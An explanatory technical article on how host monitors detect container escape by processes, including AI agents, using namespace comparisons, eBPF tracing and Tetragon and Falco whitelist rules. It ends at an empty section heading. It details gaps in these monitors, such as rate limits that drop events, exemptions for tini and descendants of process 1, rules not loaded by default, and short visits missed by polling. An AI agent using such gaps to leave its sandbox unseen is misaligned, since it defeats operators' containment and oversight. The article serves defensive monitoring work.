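# Detecting container escape by software agents from namespace changes and whitelist violations

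## What is a container, and what counts as escaping from one?

A container is a group of processes (running programs) on a Linux machine that share the machine's kernel but see only a restricted part of what the machine holds. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory, opens files and decides what each process may do. Container escape occurs when a process in a container gains access to the machine itself, or to a neighboring container, that its isolation should have denied. Operators who run untrusted or unpredictable software in containers often place a monitor on the host (the machine and its main operating system) to raise an alarm at signs of escape. One sign is that a process has moved into the wrong namespace, a kernel object that gives its member processes their own view of some resource. Another is that a process has touched a file that a preset whitelist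 does not permit.

### Ordinary processes on a shared kernel

A container shares the kernel of its host, whereas a virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, on top of a program that divides up the physical hardware. When a program in a container opens a file, its request (a system call) goes to the same kernel that serves every other program on the host. An administrator who lists the host's running processes will also see those in the container, though under different numbers from the ones they have inside it. According to *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (Wiegratz, 2023), sharing one operating system is often lighter and more efficient than running several virtual machines, but it isolates less completely.

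A program called a container runtime sets up the kernel features that impose these restrictions, then starts the container's first process. The container's files usually come from an image, a stack of filesystem snapshots that combine into one directory tree, and a runtime can start many containers from the same image. The Linux kernel has no single object that represents a container, only processes with attributes that the runtime set. A monitor therefore has to work out which container a process belongs to from those attributes, of which namespaces are the most informative.

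### What the eight namespaces hide

The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types of namespace. Every process belongs to one namespace of each type, and changes to the resource that a namespace isolates are visible only to processes in that namespace.

| Namespace | What it hides from a contained process |
|---|---|
| Mount | The host's arrangement of filesystems; the process can have a directory tree of its own |
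| Process ID (PID) | Processes outside the container; numbering inside starts again at 1 |
| Network | The host's network devices, addresses, routing tables and ports |
| IPC (inter-process communication) | Message queues and similar channels that outside processes use to exchange data |
| UTS (after an old term, "Unix Time-Sharing") | The host's name and its NIS domain name, a label from an older directory service |
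| User | The host's user and group numbers; an administrator inside can map to an ordinary user outside |
| Cgroup | The process's place in the host's hierarchy of resource groups |
| Time | The host's time since boot and its steadily advancing "monotonic" clock, though not the calendar date |

The mount namespace matters most for escapes because it controls which files a process can reach. It is also the oldest namespace, dating from 2002. Its kernel flag has the generic name CLONE_NEWNS, for "new namespace", because nobody had yet planned the other seven. In a log, the flag refers only to the mount namespace.

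A process in a separate namespace may still see what the host sees. A new mount namespace starts as a copy of the old one's mounts, so it shows the host's files until the runtime puts the container's own in their place. An operator can also choose not to give a container its own namespace of some type, for instance by letting it use the host's network namespace so that it can manage the network. The eight namespace memberships of a contained process therefore need not all differ from the host's, and a monitor needs a record of the ones that container started with.

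Kubernetes, the widely used software for running containers across many machines, has its own "namespaces", which are different from the kernel's. Kubernetes' *Namespaces* explains that they separate groups of resources within one cluster and provide a scope for names, so two teams can each have a service called "web" if each team has a namespace. They are entries in Kubernetes' own records, and assigning a process to a different one does not by itself change the process's kernel namespaces. From here on, "namespace" always has the kernel's meaning.

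### Identifiers, and the calls that change them

The kernel lists each process's namespaces under the directory /proc. For process 1234, /proc/1234/ns holds one entry per namespace type, and reading an entry gives a short text such as "mnt:[4026531840]". The letters are the type and the digits are an inode number, a serial number of the kind filesystems give to files. Two processes share a namespace when the device ID and inode number behind their entries match. Linux man-pages' *unshare(2)* gives an example in which one shell's entry shows mount namespace 4026531840 and a second shell's shows 4026532325, so the two are in different mount namespaces. A monitor can make the same comparison between a contained process and a process known to be on the host, if it has permission to inspect both.

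Three system calls set or change which namespaces a process belongs to. *Clone* starts a new process and can put it into new namespaces, leaving the parent where it was. *Unshare* moves the calling process into a new namespace. *Setns* moves the caller into an existing namespace, so it is the call most directly relevant when a process ends up in the host's namespaces. Since Linux 5.8, one setns call can change several memberships at once, according to Linux man-pages' *setns(2)*; in the older form, each call changes one.

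Process-ID (PID) namespaces are an exception, because a process stays in the same one for life. If it calls unshare or setns with that type, the kernel applies the change only to children the process creates afterwards. A separate entry in /proc, "pid_for_children", shows which namespace those children will enter. A monitor that watches only the ordinary PID namespace entry of a running process will therefore see no change after these calls, so it has to check the process's children. Time namespaces also have a separate entry for children.

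The kernel also restricts which processes may make such moves. Creating most types of namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative permission. To join another mount namespace, a process needs that permission both in its own user namespace and in the user namespace that owns the target, along with CAP_SYS_CHROOT. The kernel does not let a process join a PID namespace above its own. An ordinary contained process that tries to enter the host's mount namespace should therefore get an error. If it succeeds, either someone gave the container too many privileges or something has already defeated the kernel's checks.

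User namespaces are the big exception, because since Linux 3.8 a process has needed no privilege to create one. The process holds a full set of permissions inside the user namespace it creates, which lets it create other types of namespace in the same unshare call. Plenty of legitimate software does this. Chrome, for example, uses user, PID and network namespaces to isolate the processes that draw web pages. Namespace transitions, in which a running process leaves one namespace for another, are therefore routine on many machines. An alarm at every transition would be useless, so a detector has to consider where the process came from and where it went.

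### Limits, permissions and places to watch

Namespaces control what a process sees. Other parts of the kernel control how much it can use and what it may do.

**Cgroups** (control groups) collect processes into sets and limit each set's use of resources such as processor time, memory and disk bandwidth. They also help a monitor attribute a process to its container, since changing the cgroup *namespace* with setns doesn't change the process's actual cgroup. However, a process's cgroup can still be tampered with. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a survey of cloud security, reports a study in which containers separated processes from their original cgroups and exceeded their resource limits by up to 200 times.

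**Capabilities** divide the administrator's traditionally unlimited powers into separate permissions, such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A container's "root" user may hold only a few of them.

**Seccomp** filters system calls and can block a process from making calls such as *mount*, which attaches a filesystem to the directory tree. It works only when enabled, and Baviskar and colleagues cite an examination of five commercial container platforms in which some containers had it disabled.

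**Linux Security Modules (LSM) hooks** are points in the kernel where a security module can allow or refuse an operation before it takes effect. One hook checks permission whenever a process accesses a file. Smalley, Fraser and Vance stress in *Linux Security Modules* that the framework adds no security by itself; modules such as SELinux supply the rules.

**eBPF** lets an operator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to chosen points. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how a verifier first checks whether each program is safe to execute. Monitoring tools commonly use eBPF because it lets them observe the kernel from inside without changing its source code.

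### When a boundary crossing is an escape

The standard reference is technique T1611, *Escape to Host* (2021), in MITRE ATT&CK, the American nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of attackers' methods. It describes adversaries who "break out of a container or virtualized environment" and so reach the underlying host. The entry covers Windows and virtual machines as well as Linux containers. It is slightly narrower than the definition used here in one respect, because it treats access to other containers as something that follows once the attacker has the host. Our definition also counts a process that gets into another container's files directly.

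MITRE's wording also assumes an adversary. This assumption doesn't help a monitor, because the kernel records actions, not motives. A program that reaches the host through a bug has escaped, just as one controlled by an attacker has. Whether anyone intended the escape is a question for the later investigation.

The phrase "should have denied" is the harder part of the definition. If a developer gives a container access to one project folder on the host, a process that edits files there is doing its job. If the developer carelessly attaches the host's entire directory tree instead, the kernel will permit access to all of it, and a process can read the host's password file without breaking any kernel rule. MITRE nonetheless classes this as a route to escape, and cites the Doki malware, whose container had the host's root directory attached in this way. The two cases differ in what the operator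 intended, and the kernel has no record of that unless somebody writes it down as a rule. Much of the work in detection is writing such rules.

Many escapes result from careless configuration, and others from software defects. Contained processes make their system calls to the host's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel is also a flaw in the container's isolation. Baviskar and colleagues report one taxonomy of 223 container vulnerabilities, in which 56.82% of a subset of 88 common ones could breach a container with default settings. Those defaults date from the time of the study, so the figure does not estimate present risk. The same taxonomy found that capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control (such as SELinux) were more effective than the container's isolation at stopping a process from gaining extra privileges. Namespaces were used to partition a machine's resources long before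 anyone relied on them to contain an attacker.

Monitoring tools often blur the difference between an attempted escape and a successful one. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) recommends that defenders on Linux log calls to unshare, mount, keyctl (which manages stored keys) and setns by contained processes, and look for new processes on the host, or changes to it, within a window of, for example, 60 seconds. The logged calls are evidence of attempts at most. The kernel may have refused a call, and a monitor that records only the request can't detect the refusal. Even a successful call may not be an escape, because a process that unshares its mount namespace enters a new one, which may give it no access to anything it lacked before. A successful escape requires access to something outside the boundary, as when a process runs with the host's mount namespace or changes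 a host file. The MITRE text also classes "process execution outside container namespaces" as an attempt, although by that point the process may well have escaped.

Raising an alarm when a system call is refused gives the operator time to stop the container, but it also produces many false alarms. Waiting until a process in the container first accesses the host gives stronger evidence of an escape, but the alarm comes later, perhaps after the damage is done.

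### AI agents, and the two signals

Here, an AI agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files through tools. Ordinary server software does roughly the same things every day, and its authors have usually tested it. An agent writes its commands as it works, based on the task, the output of the last command and sometimes text that a stranger has placed where the agent will read it, so nobody has reviewed the commands in advance. Running the agent in a container can limit the damage if, for example, it deletes the wrong directory.

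Containers are also a practical way to run agents. An operator can start each task from the same image, let the agent install whatever it needs, and delete the container at the end. Someone who trains or tests agents may want thousands of identical workspaces at once, and a container uses fewer resources than a virtual machine. These advantages don't mean that a container will isolate the agent securely. Wiegratz lists the idea of a "safe sandbox" for running untrusted code among the common misconceptions about containers, and the commands an agent improvises are untrusted code.

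Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in a web application. It has a shell inside its container, a copy of the source code, and the usual programming tools. The monitor on the host has recorded the container's namespace identifiers. Some minutes into the task, a process descended from the agent's shell has the host's mount namespace identifier instead of the container's. This mismatch is the namespace signal. To detect it, the monitor has to observe the change as it happens or find the mismatch in a later check. It also needs a list of permitted transitions, because the runtime and the operator's tools cross the same boundary during normal operation.

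In another run, the namespace identifiers stay the same, but a process opens a file that holds the host's login credentials. The process could reach the file without leaving its namespaces because somebody had mounted the wrong host directory when setting up the container. The signal this time is that the process accessed a file it shouldn't have. Detecting this requires a whitelist of what the process may read, write or execute, and a monitor that can distinguish files by more than their names. A container normally has its own /etc/passwd, and it is fine for an agent to read that one.

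## How can a monitor see a process change namespace?

A monitor can use state comparison or event tracing to catch a process that has left its container's namespaces. In state comparison, the monitor records which namespaces the container started with and later checks whether its processes are still in them. In event tracing, a small program in the kernel runs whenever a process makes a call that can change its namespaces, and reports the call to the monitor. State comparison can detect a change however it was made, but may detect it too late. Event tracing reports changes immediately, but only those made by routes it was set up to watch.

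### Comparing processes with a record

When a container starts, the monitor reads the namespace entries of the container's first process under /proc and stores the identifiers. It then goes through the container's processes at intervals, reads the same entries for each one, and looks for a difference. Write A(c, t) for the set of identifiers of type t recorded for container c, and id(p, t) for the identifier that process p has now. The rule is:

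*Raise an alarm about a process p in container c if, for some namespace type t, id(p, t) is not in A(c, t).*

Suppose the record for the mount type holds only 4026532325. If a process in the container has mount namespace 4026531840, the monitor raises an alarm, even if the other seven identifiers match. If 4026531840 is the host's mount namespace, the alarm is urgent.

The rule uses a set because a container can have several legitimate namespaces of one type. A browser in the container may create a new network namespace for its own sandbox, and the monitor must add that namespace's identifier to the set to avoid a false alarm. But if the operator let the container use the host's network namespace, the set includes the host's identifier from the start, and a process that uses the host's network will never break the rule.

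A monitor that uses namespaces to identify a process's container will lose track of a process that changes its namespaces, because the process then looks like a host process. The monitor therefore needs other evidence of the process's origin, such as its cgroup or its chain of parent processes.

A program's threads (its separately running strands) can be in different network namespaces because, according to Linux man-pages, setns moves the calling thread. A monitor that reads only the main thread's entry will miss a change made by another thread. The kernel can also reuse a namespace's identifier once the namespace is gone, so the monitor should delete a container's record when the container stops.

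### The Jian and Chen defense, and a version inside the kernel

In 2017, Jian and Chen proposed a state-comparison defense for Docker, a widely used container platform. It addresses attacks in which a program inside a container exploits a flaw in the shared kernel to gain root privilege on the host. The defense inspects the status of processes' namespaces to find anomalous processes and prevent the escape.

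Later accounts of their tests differ in how much they claim. *Lic-Sec* (2020), which presents a tool for generating Docker security profiles, says the defense targets escapes that switch namespaces and reports that it stopped "some real-world attacks". Baviskar and colleagues say it works against both known attacks and zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders don't yet know about), but that Docker's shared kernel remains a fundamental limitation. Neither account gives the number of attacks tried or the rate of false alarms, so the tests are evidence that the method can work, but an operator can't tell from them how often it will.

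The zero-day claim is plausible within limits. A monitor that checks which namespaces a process ended up in can detect unfamiliar exploits as well as familiar ones, because the check doesn't depend on which flaw was used. This works only if the exploit changes the process's namespaces and the kernel still reports them accurately, which an attacker who controls the kernel can prevent.

Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG), a kernel module that looks for signs of exploitation, makes a similar check from inside the kernel. Zabrocki (2020), in *LKRG vs namespaces escpae (docker?)*, a message to the project's mailing list, announced that LKRG now validates each thread's namespace configuration, which deals with the thread problem above. He said LKRG "might have a chance" to detect Docker escapes that use kernel bugs. He had seen no problems with the new code, but he asked more people to test it and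 gave no detection rates.

The same message describes false alarms unrelated to what contained processes do. Docker relies on a kernel module called overlay to combine an image's layers. If the administrator loads overlay after LKRG, LKRG fails to install some of its hooks and then raises false alarms. Zabrocki's remedy is to load overlay at boot.

### Where to attach a tracing program

Event tracing usually uses a kprobe, a kernel facility that interrupts a chosen kernel function and runs a small program, often an eBPF one, before the function continues. The function chosen determines what the monitor can detect.

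A monitor can attach a program to the entry of the setns system call. The program runs before the kernel decides whether to allow the move, so the monitor detects refused attempts as well as successful ones. It does not detect changes made with unshare or clone.

A monitor can also trace *switch_task_namespaces*, a short function deeper in the Linux kernel that replaces a process's set of namespaces and releases the old set. Both setns and unshare reach it only after their permission checks pass, so a call to it is much better evidence of a transition than a call to either of them. But the monitor won't see refused attempts this way, and it won't see clone put a new child in different namespaces, because clone assigns them directly. The kernel also calls the function with an empty set whenever a process exits. The monitor has to ignore those calls, or it will report every exit as a transition.

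Tracee, an open-source monitor from Aqua Security, emits an event at this point. Aqua Security's *switch_task_ns* lists the event's fields: the process number and the new mount, PID, UTS, IPC, network and cgroup identifiers. The new identifiers show where the process moved, which the arguments of setns do not. The event has no field for the user or time namespace. The kernel keeps a process's user namespace with its credentials, outside the set that this function replaces, so the event shows no changed identifier when a process moves only to another user namespace. A companion event, described in Aqua Security's *init namespaces*, gives the initial identifiers as a baseline, including those for user and time.

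The kernel can also produce namespace records. Hari Bathini, a kernel developer, added an option to the performance tool *perf* that collects the records the kernel emits on fork (the traditional call for starting a child process), clone, setns and unshare. This covers more than either function does, but it produces a record for every new process.

| Where the monitor looks | What it learns | What it misses |
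|---|---|---|
| Entry to setns | Every attempt to join a namespace, refused or not | Moves through unshare and clone; the identity of the target |
| switch_task_namespaces, as Tracee uses it | Completed switches, with six new identifiers | Refused attempts; children that clone places in new namespaces; user and time identifiers |
| perf namespace records | Activity through fork, clone, setns and unshare | Changes made by corrupting kernel memory |
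| Periodic check of /proc | The present state, whatever caused it | Refused attempts; anything that starts and ends between checks |

According to Linux man-pages, a process can call setns with a file descriptor that another process opened and passed to it. A monitor that only watches for processes opening another process's namespace entries in /proc may therefore not see which process changes namespace.

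### Tetragon's policy and its sample event

Tetragon is an open-source eBPF monitor, mainly for Kubernetes. Its *Namespace access monitoring* documents a policy for the first row of the table. The policy sets Tetragon to watch the function sys_setns and record both arguments as integers. It also marks the function as a system call so that Tetragon can find the right version for the machine's processor. The policy has no filter, so Tetragon reports every setns call on the machine, including those from the host's own processes.

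To demonstrate the policy, the documentation has an operator open a shell in a demonstration container and run nsenter, a standard command for entering namespaces. The command asks for five namespaces of process 1: mount, UTS, network, IPC and PID. The resulting event, from January 30, 2026, contains these fields among others:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| binary | /usr/bin/nsenter | The program that called setns |
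| pid | 63066 | Its process number on the host |
| container pid | 37 | Its process number inside the container |
| uid | 0 | It was running as root |
| auid | 4294967295 | No login session is on record for it |
| pod namespace, pod name | default, xwing | Kubernetes' labels; this "namespace" is the Kubernetes kind |
| container name | spaceship | The container from which the call came |
| parent binary | /bin/bash | The shell that started nsenter |
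| function_name | \_\_x64_sys_setns | The kernel function, in its version for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors |
| first argument | 3 | A file descriptor |
| second argument | 134217728 | The namespace type requested |
| action | KPROBE_ACTION_POST | Tetragon reported the call and did nothing else |
| time | 18:15:20.001 UTC | When the call occurred |

The event also has an exec_id, which encodes the machine's name, a start time in nanoseconds and the process number in base64 (a way of writing data as plain text). The kernel reuses process numbers, so this combination identifies a process more reliably than the number alone. A parent_exec_id links nsenter to its shell, and an investigator can follow such links from the call back to the command that led to it.

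The second argument is easier to read in hexadecimal. 134217728 is 2 to the power 27, or 0x08000000, which is the flag CLONE_NEWIPC. The process was asking for an IPC namespace. Tetragon also gives the flags for three other types:

| Namespace | Flag | Hexadecimal | Decimal, as in an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | CLONE_NEWNS | 0x20000 | 131072 |
| IPC | CLONE_NEWIPC | 0x08000000 | 134217728 |
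| PID | CLONE_NEWPID | 0x20000000 | 536870912 |
| Network | CLONE_NEWNET | 0x40000000 | 1073741824 |

A rule that looks for exactly these numbers will miss some calls. Linux man-pages explains that if the first argument refers to a process instead of a single namespace, the second can combine several flags. A request for both the mount and network namespaces then appears as 1073872896, the sum of the two flags. Each flag is a different binary digit, so the rule should test for the digit of each namespace type being monitored. When the first argument refers to a single namespace, the second can also be 0, which accepts any type, so the monitor can't tell from that number which type the process was joining.

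The first argument is harder to use. A file descriptor is a number that a process uses for one of its own open files, and 3 is typically the first one free after standard input, output and error. Descriptor 3 in another process will be something else. The event therefore shows that nsenter asked to join an IPC namespace, but not which one.

Tetragon describes process 1 in the sample as the host's init process, the first process to start on the machine. But process numbers depend on the PID namespace in which they are looked up, and the sample's nsenter process is 63066 on the host and 37 in the container. The container evidently has its own numbering, in which process 1 would normally be the container's own first process. If so, nsenter was trying to enter namespaces it was already in, and the event would look the same as one from a real attempt to reach the host.

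The event also doesn't show whether the setns call succeeded. To find out, an operator needs the return value, which is 0 on success. Tetragon's *Selectors* documents a filter on return values for this kind of purpose.

### Killing the process that makes the call

Tetragon's documentation includes a second policy that watches the same function and adds a Sigkill action, which terminates the calling process from within the kernel as it makes the call. A selector limits the action to processes whose IDs inside the PID namespace are not 0 or 1. The selector also has followForks enabled, which extends the rule to child processes.

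This combination exempts process 1 and, because followForks also applies to the exclusion, everything that process 1 starts. It therefore covers fewer processes than Tetragon's description suggests, which is container processes other than the first. Tetragon's page on selectors uses the same combination in another example and explains that it selects processes started with *kubectl exec*, the Kubernetes command for running something in a container that is already running. Those processes are not children of process 1.

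How the operator launches an AI agent's commands would then determine whether the policy covers the agent. If a controller outside the container sends in each command through kubectl exec, the policy can kill a command that calls setns. If the agent program is the container's first process and starts its own shells, those shells are descendants of process 1 and the policy would not act on them. An operator should test the policy with a harmless setns call made the way the agent would make it. Tetragon can also filter directly on the namespace, using the keyword host_ns for the host's. A rule for processes whose PID namespace is not the host's would cover the agent in either arrangement, provided the container has its own PID namespace.

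The policy kills the process without checking which namespace it is joining, so a program that joins a namespace created inside its own container is killed too. Tetragon's Override action instead replaces the call with an error, and the program can continue or exit. For an agent in the middle of a long task, an error may be better than losing a process and its unsaved work, but it also leaves a possibly hostile process running.

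### Which way the process moved

Processes routinely move from the host into a container. When an administrator opens a shell in a container, a process that began on the host calls setns to join the container's namespaces. Debugging and network tools do the same, and on a busy machine this may happen all day. A process that starts in a container and joins the host's namespaces is much rarer and much more suspicious, and a move from one container into another is just as suspicious. Falco, another open-source monitor, has a namespace rule that must also make exceptions for legitimate tools.

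To judge the direction of a change, the monitor needs to know both the namespace the process left and the one it entered. The pod and container fields in Tetragon's sample event show only where the caller was. Tracee's event gives the new identifiers, which the monitor can compare with its records for the host and each container. If the old identifier belongs to container c and the new one is outside the set A(c, t), the process has moved outward.

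Comparing namespace identifiers does not by itself show whether a process moved from the host into the container or from the container into the host. An administrator investigating a network fault might run a tool that joins the container's network namespace but keeps the host's mount namespace, so that the host's programs remain available. A contained process that escapes into the host's mount namespace but keeps its own network namespace would have the same pair of identifiers as that tool.

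A monitor can often use the PID namespace to tell an escaped process from an administrator's tool. A process keeps its PID namespace for life, so the tool still has the host's and the escaped process still has the container's. The test fails if the container shares the host's PID namespace. It also fails if the tool chose the container's PID namespace for its children, because a child will then have the container's PID and network namespaces and the host's mount namespace, just like the escaped process. The monitor then has to check which process started the suspect one, and where.

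Tetragon has a filter that provides some of this history. Whenever a process executes a program, Tetragon records the process's namespaces, and the filter matches later events where the namespaces differ from that record. An operator could combine the filter with the host_ns keyword to find processes that started a program in another mount namespace and are now in the host's. But Tetragon replaces the record at the next execution. If a process switches namespace and then executes a shell, Tetragon records the new namespaces for the shell, and the filter finds no change in the shell's events. A monitor that keeps the container's original record avoids this problem.

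### Short-lived processes, cost and missed moments

Periodic checks often miss short visits. If a process spends d seconds in the wrong namespace and the monitor checks every T seconds, the probability that a check falls within the visit is d/T, or 1 if d is longer than T. In Tetragon's sample, nsenter called setns about 15 milliseconds after it started. If a process spent that long in the host's namespaces, a monitor that checked once a second would have a 1.5% chance of catching it. Checking ten times as often would raise the chance to 15% but take ten times the work.

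State comparison is more likely to detect an escape if the process leaves a child running. Children inherit their parent's namespaces, so a long-running shell started after the move will still be in the host's mount namespace at the next check. The method is therefore better at detecting a lasting foothold on the host than a quick theft of one file.

The overhead of polling /proc depends on the number of processes, even when nothing happens. Each process has ten entries to read, one for each of the eight namespace types and two for future children, so a full pass over 200 agent containers with ten processes each takes 20,000 reads. The overhead of tracing depends on how often the watched function runs. A tracing program attached to setns runs only when a process makes that call, whereas one attached to switch_task_namespaces also runs at every process exit, and an agent that compiles software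 can start and end thousands of processes in a few minutes.

Tracing can also miss namespace changes. It produces no event for a process that moved before the monitor started, although a check of /proc would find that process at once. It also produces no event when an exploit overwrites the namespace information in kernel memory without calling the watched function. Settings meant to reduce noise can hide attempts too. Tetragon's optional rate limit drops an event if the same thread has already produced one with the same arguments within a set time. For setns, those arguments are a descriptor number and a type. A thread that closes descriptor 3 and opens a different namespace will probably get the number 3 again, so the rate limit can drop an attempt to enter the second namespace as a repeat of the first.

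An operator can use tracing for prompt alarms and a slower check of /proc to find processes that moved before tracing began or by a route it does not cover. The first /proc check should run as soon as the monitor starts. Both methods should use the same record of each container's namespaces, or a change recorded as legitimate for one will set off an alarm in the other.

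## How is the whitelist of permitted namespace changes written, and why does it grow?

Tetragon's sample policy reports every setns call on the machine, so somebody has to separate the escapes from the routine calls afterwards. A whitelist filters out some of the routine calls in advance. The operator lists the programs that may change namespace, and the monitor raises an alarm only when another program does so. Falco, which checks kernel events against written rules, has such a list in its rule "Change thread namespace". This rule is a useful example because users have reported false alarms from it since at least 2019.

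### The condition, clause by clause

A Falco rule consists mainly of a condition, a message and a priority. Falco sends the message when an event meets the condition. In Falco's *Default Rules*, the condition of the rule "Change thread namespace" begins with `evt.type=setns and proc_name_exists`. The first part selects setns calls, and the second requires the calling process's name to be available to Falco, so a call never raises an alarm if that name is missing.

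The rest of the condition is a series of exceptions, each introduced by "and not". They fall into these groups:

| Part of the condition | What it exempts | Where the caller can be |
|---|---|---|
| `container.id=host` together with a list of names | Programs belonging to Docker, Kubernetes and LXD (another container platform), and the nsenter command | On the host only |
| `proc.name startswith "runc"` and `proc.cmdline startswith "containerd"` | runc, which sets up containers for Docker and Kubernetes, and containerd, the service that manages it | Anywhere |
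| `proc.name in` a list that includes calico, cilium-cni and sysdig | Network plugins (programs that connect containers to a network), monitoring products and a helper called oci-umount | Anywhere |
| `proc.pname in` a list that includes kubelet, dockerd, tini and aws | Any process whose parent has one of these names | Anywhere |
| rancher_agent, calico_node, weaveworks_scope and three others | Particular products, each with a condition of its own that Falco stores under that name | Depends on the product |
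| Two entries that begin with "user_known" | Nothing, until the user fills them in | The user decides |

Falco provides the two entries in the last row for local exceptions. One is an empty list of program names, and the other is a stored condition initially set to `never_true` so that it matches nothing. A user can replace either one in a separate file without editing the rule.

If S is the set of setns calls by processes with known names, and X₁ to Xₙ are the sets of calls that the exceptions cover, then Falco raises an alarm about the calls in

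*S \ (X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ)*

Adding another exception to the whitelist can remove alerts but never add them. If the exception also covers some real escapes, the alerts for those escapes disappear along with the false alarms.

No clause refers to the namespace the process left or the one it is joining, so Falco's list permits programs rather than specific transitions. A listed program may move in either direction, including from a container to the host, as in an escape.

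### Three events under the rule

Suppose containerd starts a container on the host, and runc calls setns during startup. The event passes the first two tests, since it is a setns call and the caller's name is available to Falco. But Falco raises no alarm, because there is an exception for names that start with "runc". The exception covers a prefix because runc's helper processes have longer names, such as "runc:[2:INIT]".

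Next, a network plugin called cilium-cni joins the new container's network namespace to set up its connection. Neither the runc exception nor the containerd one applies, but "cilium-cni" is in the list of plugins and monitoring products, so Falco again raises no alarm. If the operator had installed an unlisted plugin, the same work could have raised an alarm for every new container.

The last event is the one from Tetragon's sample, in which nsenter runs inside a container with the shell bash as its parent. Falco's condition exempts nsenter only when `container.id=host`, and this process isn't on the host. Bash is not an exempt parent and no other exception applies, so Falco raises an alarm. If nsenter joins its five namespaces one at a time, the operator gets five alarms.

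The message gives the user, the process, its parent, its command and its terminal. Like Tetragon's event, it omits the result of the call and the identity of the target namespace. The command line may show the target, unless the program chose it internally.

The outcome of the last event also depends on the parent process. Tini, a small program that many container images use as their first process, is on the list of exempt parents even when it runs inside a container. If tini starts an AI agent's program and that program calls setns itself, the exception covers the call. If the agent runs a command through a shell and the command calls setns, its parent is the shell, so the call would still raise an alarm. An operator who uses tini in agent containers should remove it from the list.

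### Why a default installation does not load the rule

Falco's maintainers sort their rules into four maturity levels: stable, incubating, sandbox and deprecated. Falco's overview of July 23, 2025 lists 90 rules, 25 of them stable and 31 incubating. A default installation loads only the stable rules. "Change thread namespace" is incubating, so an operator who keeps the defaults gets no alarm when a contained process calls setns. The documentation lists the rule as "enabled", but this applies only after the operator has installed the incubating rules.

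Two of the stable rules share the MITRE number T1611 (*Escape to Host*) with "Change thread namespace". One detects a filesystem debugger running in a privileged container, and the other detects attempts to misuse the cgroup setting release_agent. Each covers one known escape method, whereas a setns rule can detect any method that uses that call.

Falco 0.36 divided the rules into stable, incubating and sandbox sets and made the default rules file much smaller. Falco announced the smaller file as a less noisy "starter" set vetted by the community. According to Falco's adoption guidance, the maintainers expect users to adjust the stable rules first. Users can add incubating or sandbox rules once the stable ones run with few false alarms and acceptable overhead. For "Change thread namespace", the rule's description includes advice to record which programs normally make the call and refine the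 rule to match.

Even when the namespace rule is loaded, its alarms may get little attention because Falco gives them the priority "notice", below "warning" and "error". The rule for package managers running in a container has the priority "error", although installing packages is an ordinary part of many agents' work. If an operator forwards only errors to the security team, the team would receive alarms about package managers but not about namespace changes.

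### The companion rule for unshare

Falco's rule for unshare, "Change namespace privileges via unshare", is also incubating, but its condition contains no program names. It applies when a process in a container calls unshare and its permitted capabilities do not include CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The container requirement makes most of the setns rule's exceptions unnecessary here, because it excludes runtimes and plugins that call unshare on the host, whatever their names.

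The rule tests for CAP_SYS_ADMIN because it is meant to find unprivileged processes that use unshare to gain permissions inside a new user namespace. It therefore ignores unshare calls by contained processes that already hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN, even though those processes are often in a better position to escape.

Falco's description of the unshare rule mentions the flags for mount and user namespaces, but the rule's condition tests neither, so creating a network namespace also raises an alarm. So does calling unshare for a purpose unrelated to namespaces, such as to stop sharing a table of open files with another process. Software that builds its own sandbox with unshare will set off the rule during normal operation. Falco advises blocking the call with seccomp in containers that don't need it, which would remove the need for a whitelist. Unlike the setns message, the unshare message includes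 the call's result, so an operator can tell blocked attempts from successful ones.

### Alarms from ordinary container management

In May 2019, GitHub user nibalizer (2019) posted Falco logs from a Kubernetes machine. They include seven alarms from the rule "Change thread namespace". Three were for "runc state", a command that reports a container's status, running as root on the host with containerd's helper as its parent process. The other four don't list a user, command or parent.

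Six of the seven alarms form three pairs, with the alarms in each pair about four microseconds apart. At that time, Falco could report the entry to a system call and the return from it as separate events, so each pair may well be a single call counted twice.

The current rule has a clause for each kind of alarm. The exception for names starting with "runc" would suppress the first three, and `proc_name_exists` should suppress the four without details. But Falco can also be missing a process's name because it dropped earlier events under heavy load, so the second clause may make the rule miss a contained process.

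In the same log, a different rule raised an alarm about Falco's own container, which had mounted several host directories to monitor the machine. Security tools need unusual access, and their vendors' names now make up a good part of the setns exceptions.

Sysdig, the company that created Falco, maintains a separate set of rules for its customers. In its August 2, 2021 changes, Sysdig added new kinds of exception to "Change thread namespace" and three other rules to deal with false alarms (*Falco Changelog 2021*, 2021). Falco's *Rule Exceptions* states that almost every rule detects some behavior that it should allow. One rule, on writing to files under /etc, had accumulated about 90 exceptions, each with its own named condition, according to Stemm's *Falco Rules Now Support Exceptions*.

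### When the runtime itself changed

A rule can run for years without false alarms, then start raising them when the software it monitors changes. On October 30, 2024, Falco began reporting critical events every few seconds on several clusters in Microsoft's cloud Kubernetes service. Their operator, wgmax (2024), asked on Microsoft's Q&A site whether the alarms indicated a malware invasion.

The alarms came from a rule against running programs from memory without storing them on disk, a common way to hide malware. The process in the sample event had runc as its parent, "5" as its name, and a path containing "memfd:runc_cloned". This suggests runc had copied itself into memory and was running the copy.

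runc makes such copies as a defense. In 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2019-5736, through which a container could overwrite the runc program on the host. If runc runs from a temporary copy, the original is out of reach. According to runc's *memfd-bind*, the copy lasts only a few hundred milliseconds when someone starts a container in one step or runs a command in an existing one. Some earlier versions of runc could use a lighter protection based on a read-only mount. The release notes for runc 1.1.15 explain that the developers removed it because of performance problems, and that runc now makes the copy in all cases.

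wgmax's post doesn't give the version of runc, so the connection with 1.1.15 is an inference, though the path fits it well. If it is right, a defense against container escape caused a stream of alarms that looked like an intrusion. The rule involved is also one of the 25 stable ones, so a record of low noise did not protect users from the change.

Process names make exceptions awkward to write. Falco provides a list, known_memfd_execution_processes, for programs that legitimately run from memory. Adding "5" to it would probably stop the alarms, but would also exempt any other process with that name. The name is probably just the number of the file descriptor through which runc started the copy, so it doesn't identify runc. An exception that also required runc as the parent and the expected path would be narrower. The setns rule has the opposite problem. Its exception covers names starting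 with "runc", so it would not apply if runc called setns under the name "5".

### Elastic's list for unshare

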